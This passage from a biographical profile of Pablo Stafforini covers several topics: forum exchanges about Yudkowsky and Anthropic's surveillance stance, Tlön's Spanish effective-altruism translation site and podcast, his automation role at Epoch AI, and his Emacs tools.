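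Another concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about the dangers of advanced AI. A forum user claimed that around 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky still favoured symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, over deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's systems. The user complained that Yudkowsky had never explained his change of mind. Someone else called this made up and cited a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky rejected the traditional symbolic approach. The first user insisted that Yudkowsky had said in a Facebook group that deep learning wasn't "the royal road to AGI".

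Stafforini, posting as Pablo, asked whether the user could find the post. If Yudkowsky had said this, he wrote, it would be "a relevant negative update about his overall prediction track record". Stafforini's condition was narrower than the original accusation, because a person can doubt deep learning without believing in symbolic AI. The user later went back to the old Facebook comments and, on 18 January 2026, added a note admitting to misremembering important details and telling readers to treat the recollections as unreliable.

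The exchange about Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was more heated. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* explains why the company, which Amodei heads, would not let the US Department of War use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department had threatened to drop Anthropic as a supplier and label it a "supply chain risk". The comments are undated, but the statement mentions the label only as a threat, so it was written before the department applied the label. The department had done so by September 2026.

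A forum user pointed out that the objection covered only domestic surveillance, and asked whether Anthropic thought mass surveillance of everyone else was fine. Stafforini replied that people seemed to find something negative to say about Anthropic whatever it did. The user answered that they couldn't remember criticising the company before and considered it fairly responsible on AI safety. As a non-American, however, they were uneasy about the statement, and they thought liberal democracies should oppose mass surveillance in general.

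Stafforini apologised, saying he hadn't meant this user in particular and should have posted his remark as a separate comment. He also opposed mass surveillance, and it made "zero difference" to him whether the people being watched were American. He was frustrated that critics of Anthropic often ignored "the complexity of the situation and the hard tradeoffs they face".

So the two agreed on surveillance. The user had also raised a fair point about the statement, which explicitly supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but Stafforini's first reply didn't address that point. Stafforini's broader complaint may be right about other critics, but he gave no examples and didn't say which tradeoffs he meant.

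## Translation at Tlön and the move to Epoch AI

Stafforini's next known job was running Tlön, which translates writing on effective altruism and existential risk. The name probably comes from a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which a secret society invents a planet called Tlön and compiles its encyclopedia.

It is unclear who founded Tlön, or when. In May 2023 Samotsvety still described Stafforini as an encyclopedia editor. By 11 March 2025, when Tlön officially opened its Spanish site, the team had translated more than 650,000 words. At a typical professional pace of around 2,500 words a day, that is a year's work for one person or several months' work for three. So Tlön was probably active by 2024, although machine translation could have made the work much faster.

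The size of the staff is also uncertain. Stafforini announced the site with two people called Leo and Federico. Leo may be Leonardo, his former assistant on the wiki.

### Money for translation

Tlön's main known funder was Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism. It recommended a grant of $653,072 for translating and distributing content on AI safety, global catastrophic risks and effective altruism. Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists the grant without a date. The grant was nearly eight times the total of Stafforini's three wiki grants.

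A member of the Open Philanthropy team behind such grants explained in *[Read this first] Update to Open Philanthropy's Translation Program* (2023) that the team wanted more people to be well placed to work on global catastrophic risks, and hoped that good books, articles and podcasts would help. The team was also moving away from funding people who mainly wanted to translate texts themselves and had no plans to oversee other translators. An organisation like Tlön suited this policy better than a translator working alone.

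Dividing the grant by the 650,000 words gives about a dollar a word, compared with Sempere's $0.79 for the wiki. This isn't a real price, because the grant also covered distribution and perhaps other languages, and Tlön may have had other income.

### The Spanish site

The site, altruismoeficaz.net, is a free library of writing on effective altruism. According to *Announcing altruismoeficaz.net* (2025), it opened with the *EA Handbook* (a collection of introductory readings), dozens of other well-known articles, a short biography of each author, and hundreds of entries from the EA Wiki. Since Stafforini had written much of the wiki, Tlön was probably translating a good deal of its director's own work. It is unclear whether Tlön also translated whole books.

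For the launch, the team chose articles that had been important or influential in the movement. After that, it planned to translate two to four articles a month, prioritising new ones, such as reports by effective altruism organisations and posts that the editors of the EA Forum or LessWrong had singled out. It aimed to publish each translation within a week of the English original.

The team didn't explain how it translated the material. It used AI for several other tasks, including summarizing thousands of cited works, so it may well have used machine translation too, with people checking the results.

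The team replaced each reference with a unique key, from which the software generated the full citation. This took more work than copying the English references, but it let the site show a cited work's details in Spanish and automatically cite a Spanish translation if there was one. The software could also produce a much shorter citation for the audio version.

The site also borrowed the EA Wiki's tag system. Tags are especially useful in translation, because the article behind a tag may be the only Spanish introduction to an idea.

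Finally, the software produced a recording. Tlön had once used human narrators, and Martin Wullich, a well-known Argentine voice actor, read some of the articles, including Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", on the value lost by delaying the settlement of space. But human narration was expensive and hard to organise, so the team tried five computer speech services and chose ElevenLabs. It cost about ten times as much as the next best, Microsoft Azure, which mispronounced some Spanish words. AI also described the images for listeners and put the mathematics into words. The recordings included notes that added to the argument but left out those that only gave a source.

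The team published no figures on readers or listeners. The announcement got 37 points and no comments on the EA Forum, but most people there can read the originals, so this is a poor guide to demand.

The podcast feed of recordings, Altruismo Eficaz, was still online in February 2026, but it is unclear how long Tlön kept adding translations. In 2025 Tlön was also adapting the site's code for Arabic, French, Italian, Korean and Japanese versions. It is also unclear whether any of these versions launched.

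### *La bisagra de la historia*

Ten months before the site's official launch, Stafforini had started a podcast for Spanish speakers with Laura González Salmerón. Pablo Melchor contributed occasionally, and Amplify gave financial support. The podcast's title means "the hinge of history", a phrase associated with the philosopher Derek Parfit. It refers to the idea that people alive now have an unusually large influence on the long-run future, perhaps because they will decide how humanity handles powerful new technologies.

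The hosts interview Spanish-speaking experts on what they consider some of the century's most important problems. *Announcing La bisagra de la historia, a Spanish-speaking podcast* (2024) introduced the first two episodes. In one, Adrià Garriga-Alonso discussed existential risk from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In the other, José Jaime Villalobos explained how law could protect future generations, including by regulating AI and synthetic biology.

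The hosts promised a new episode at the beginning of every month, but the next one took almost nine months. When a listener asked what had happened, one of the podcast's makers replied in the comments on *New episode of La Bisagra de la Historia* that things had "got delayed for a variety of reasons". An interview from two months earlier was still being edited.

In the third episode, released on 10 February 2025, Laura Sofía Castro discussed measuring the effects of public policy and her organisation's work to reduce violence in Latin America with cognitive behavioural therapy. The fourth, released on 7 March, was the delayed interview with Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, who explained how computing power, data and better algorithms drive progress in AI and what might slow it down.

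In April 2026, that was still the latest episode on González Salmerón and Stafforini's list in *La bisagra de la historia*. The original schedule would have produced 23 new episodes since the launch, but only two had appeared. Stafforini still called himself a co-host in May 2026, but the podcast appears to be dormant.

### The move to Epoch AI

Stafforini started working for Epoch AI, Sevilla's organisation, about a year after that episode. Its staff collect data on trends such as the growth in computing power and study where AI may be heading. The organisation also sells custom research and advice.

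Stafforini probably joined Epoch AI between 20 April and the end of May 2026. Epoch AI's staff page listed 23 people on 20 April, but not him. The organization had added two people to the page and removed one since 7 March, so it was reasonably up to date. In May, Stafforini wrote on his website that he was "in charge of automating the organization's workflows".

A later copy of the team page lists him as an operations associate, and by October he was calling himself AI Enablement Manager. This may have been a promotion or just a new name for the same job. "Enablement" usually means helping colleagues use a tool well, so the newer title suggests that, besides automating tasks himself, he helps Epoch's staff use AI.

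Tlön seems to have kept operating after Stafforini left. He wrote about his role as executive director in the past tense but about Tlön's work in the present tense, and he didn't name a successor. In November 2026, the published settings for his text editor still included Tlön's account among those whose code he updates. He may still help with its software, or he may have just left the setting in place.

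He also does not seem to have described any particular workflow he has automated at Epoch. The best clues are the tools he has published, though he wrote them for himself and it is unclear how many his colleagues use.

### Software and flashcards

Most of these tools are for Emacs, a text editor that users can extend by writing programs in its own language. Stafforini started using it in 2020. In *My Emacs config*, he warns readers that he is "not a programmer" and has a background in the humanities. He says he barely knew the difference between a function and a variable when he started. His settings now contain more than 7,500 lines of code, with explanations.

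In *My Emacs packages*, Stafforini lists 24 Emacs add-ons that he kept private until recently. About a third involve AI. One lets him use the same commands to run several coding agents (AI programs that write and change software for a user), such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Another turns the agents' logs into readable text so that he can search what they did. Yet another lets him comment on a document and send the comments to an agent, which replies in the same file.

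Other add-ons are for office work. One syncs his own files with Google Docs in both directions, and another does the same with Linear, a task tracker for teams. The Linear add-on compares his edits and his colleagues' with the last version they shared, so that neither side unknowingly overwrites the other. Someone automating a research organisation's routine work could use all of these, but most of the list is for his personal use, including add-ons for dictionaries, music and messaging.

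AI agents probably wrote some of this code, though it is unclear how much. His settings include a folder of scripts named after Claude, and one script records when an update has finished so that an agent can wait for it. The list is therefore better evidence that he can get useful software built than that he has become a skilled programmer.

One small add-on, related to his interest in forecasting, calculates the Kelly criterion, a formula for what fraction of one's money to bet to make it grow as fast as possible over many bets. If *p* is the probability of winning and *b* is the profit on each pound staked, the fraction is *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of winning an even-money bet, where *b* is 1, should stake 0.6 − 0.4, or 20 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance, the stake is zero. The result is right only if the probability is, so an overconfident forecaster will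 bet too much.

Stafforini also publishes EA-numbers, a set of Anki flashcards with key numbers he thinks every effective altruist should know. Anki is a program that repeats each card at increasing intervals as the user remembers it. One of his add-ons uses a language model to write new Anki cards from a web page or document.

### A quotation on his website

Stafforini's website has separate sections for quotations, his notes and the works he cites. When he links one note to another, the software adds a link back at the bottom of the second, so readers can find related notes without a list of categories.

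One of the quotations is by C. D. Broad, whose bibliography Stafforini compiled. In *Autobiographical notes*, Broad (2022) recalls blowing out all the candles on his 80th birthday cake in 1967 with one breath. He thought philosophy had been good training for this, since so much of it consists of "emitting hot air".

The quotation starts as its own text file, which Stafforini writes in Emacs. The file contains Broad's words and a short key that identifies the source. A separate bibliography, shared by the whole site, contains the title of Broad's memoir, the 2022 book in which Joel Walmsley published it, and the page numbers.

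Stafforini then exports the file to a simpler format for the web, and the software replaces the key with a placeholder. Hugo, the program that builds the site, looks up the placeholder in the bibliography and prints the full reference below the quotation. The memoir also gets its own page, which lists every note and quotation that cites it. If Stafforini corrects a page number in the bibliography, the correction appears everywhere the next time he builds the site.

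Finally, he runs a script that builds the pages, makes a search index and uploads everything to the site's hosting company. He starts it manually, so saved changes don't go online until he decides to publish them.

He can also show the quotation inside a note without copying it, so he only has to correct it in one place. The note contains an instruction to fetch the passage from its original file, and readers see the passage as part of the text.

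The quotation is older than this system. Stafforini dated it 27 August 2022 in *Humorous*, a feed from an earlier version of the site, when he still sorted quotations by subject tags. The site also has a second account of the birthday, from a 1997 article about Broad in the journal *Philosophy*. Stafforini quotes that article's version of the joke on the article's own page.
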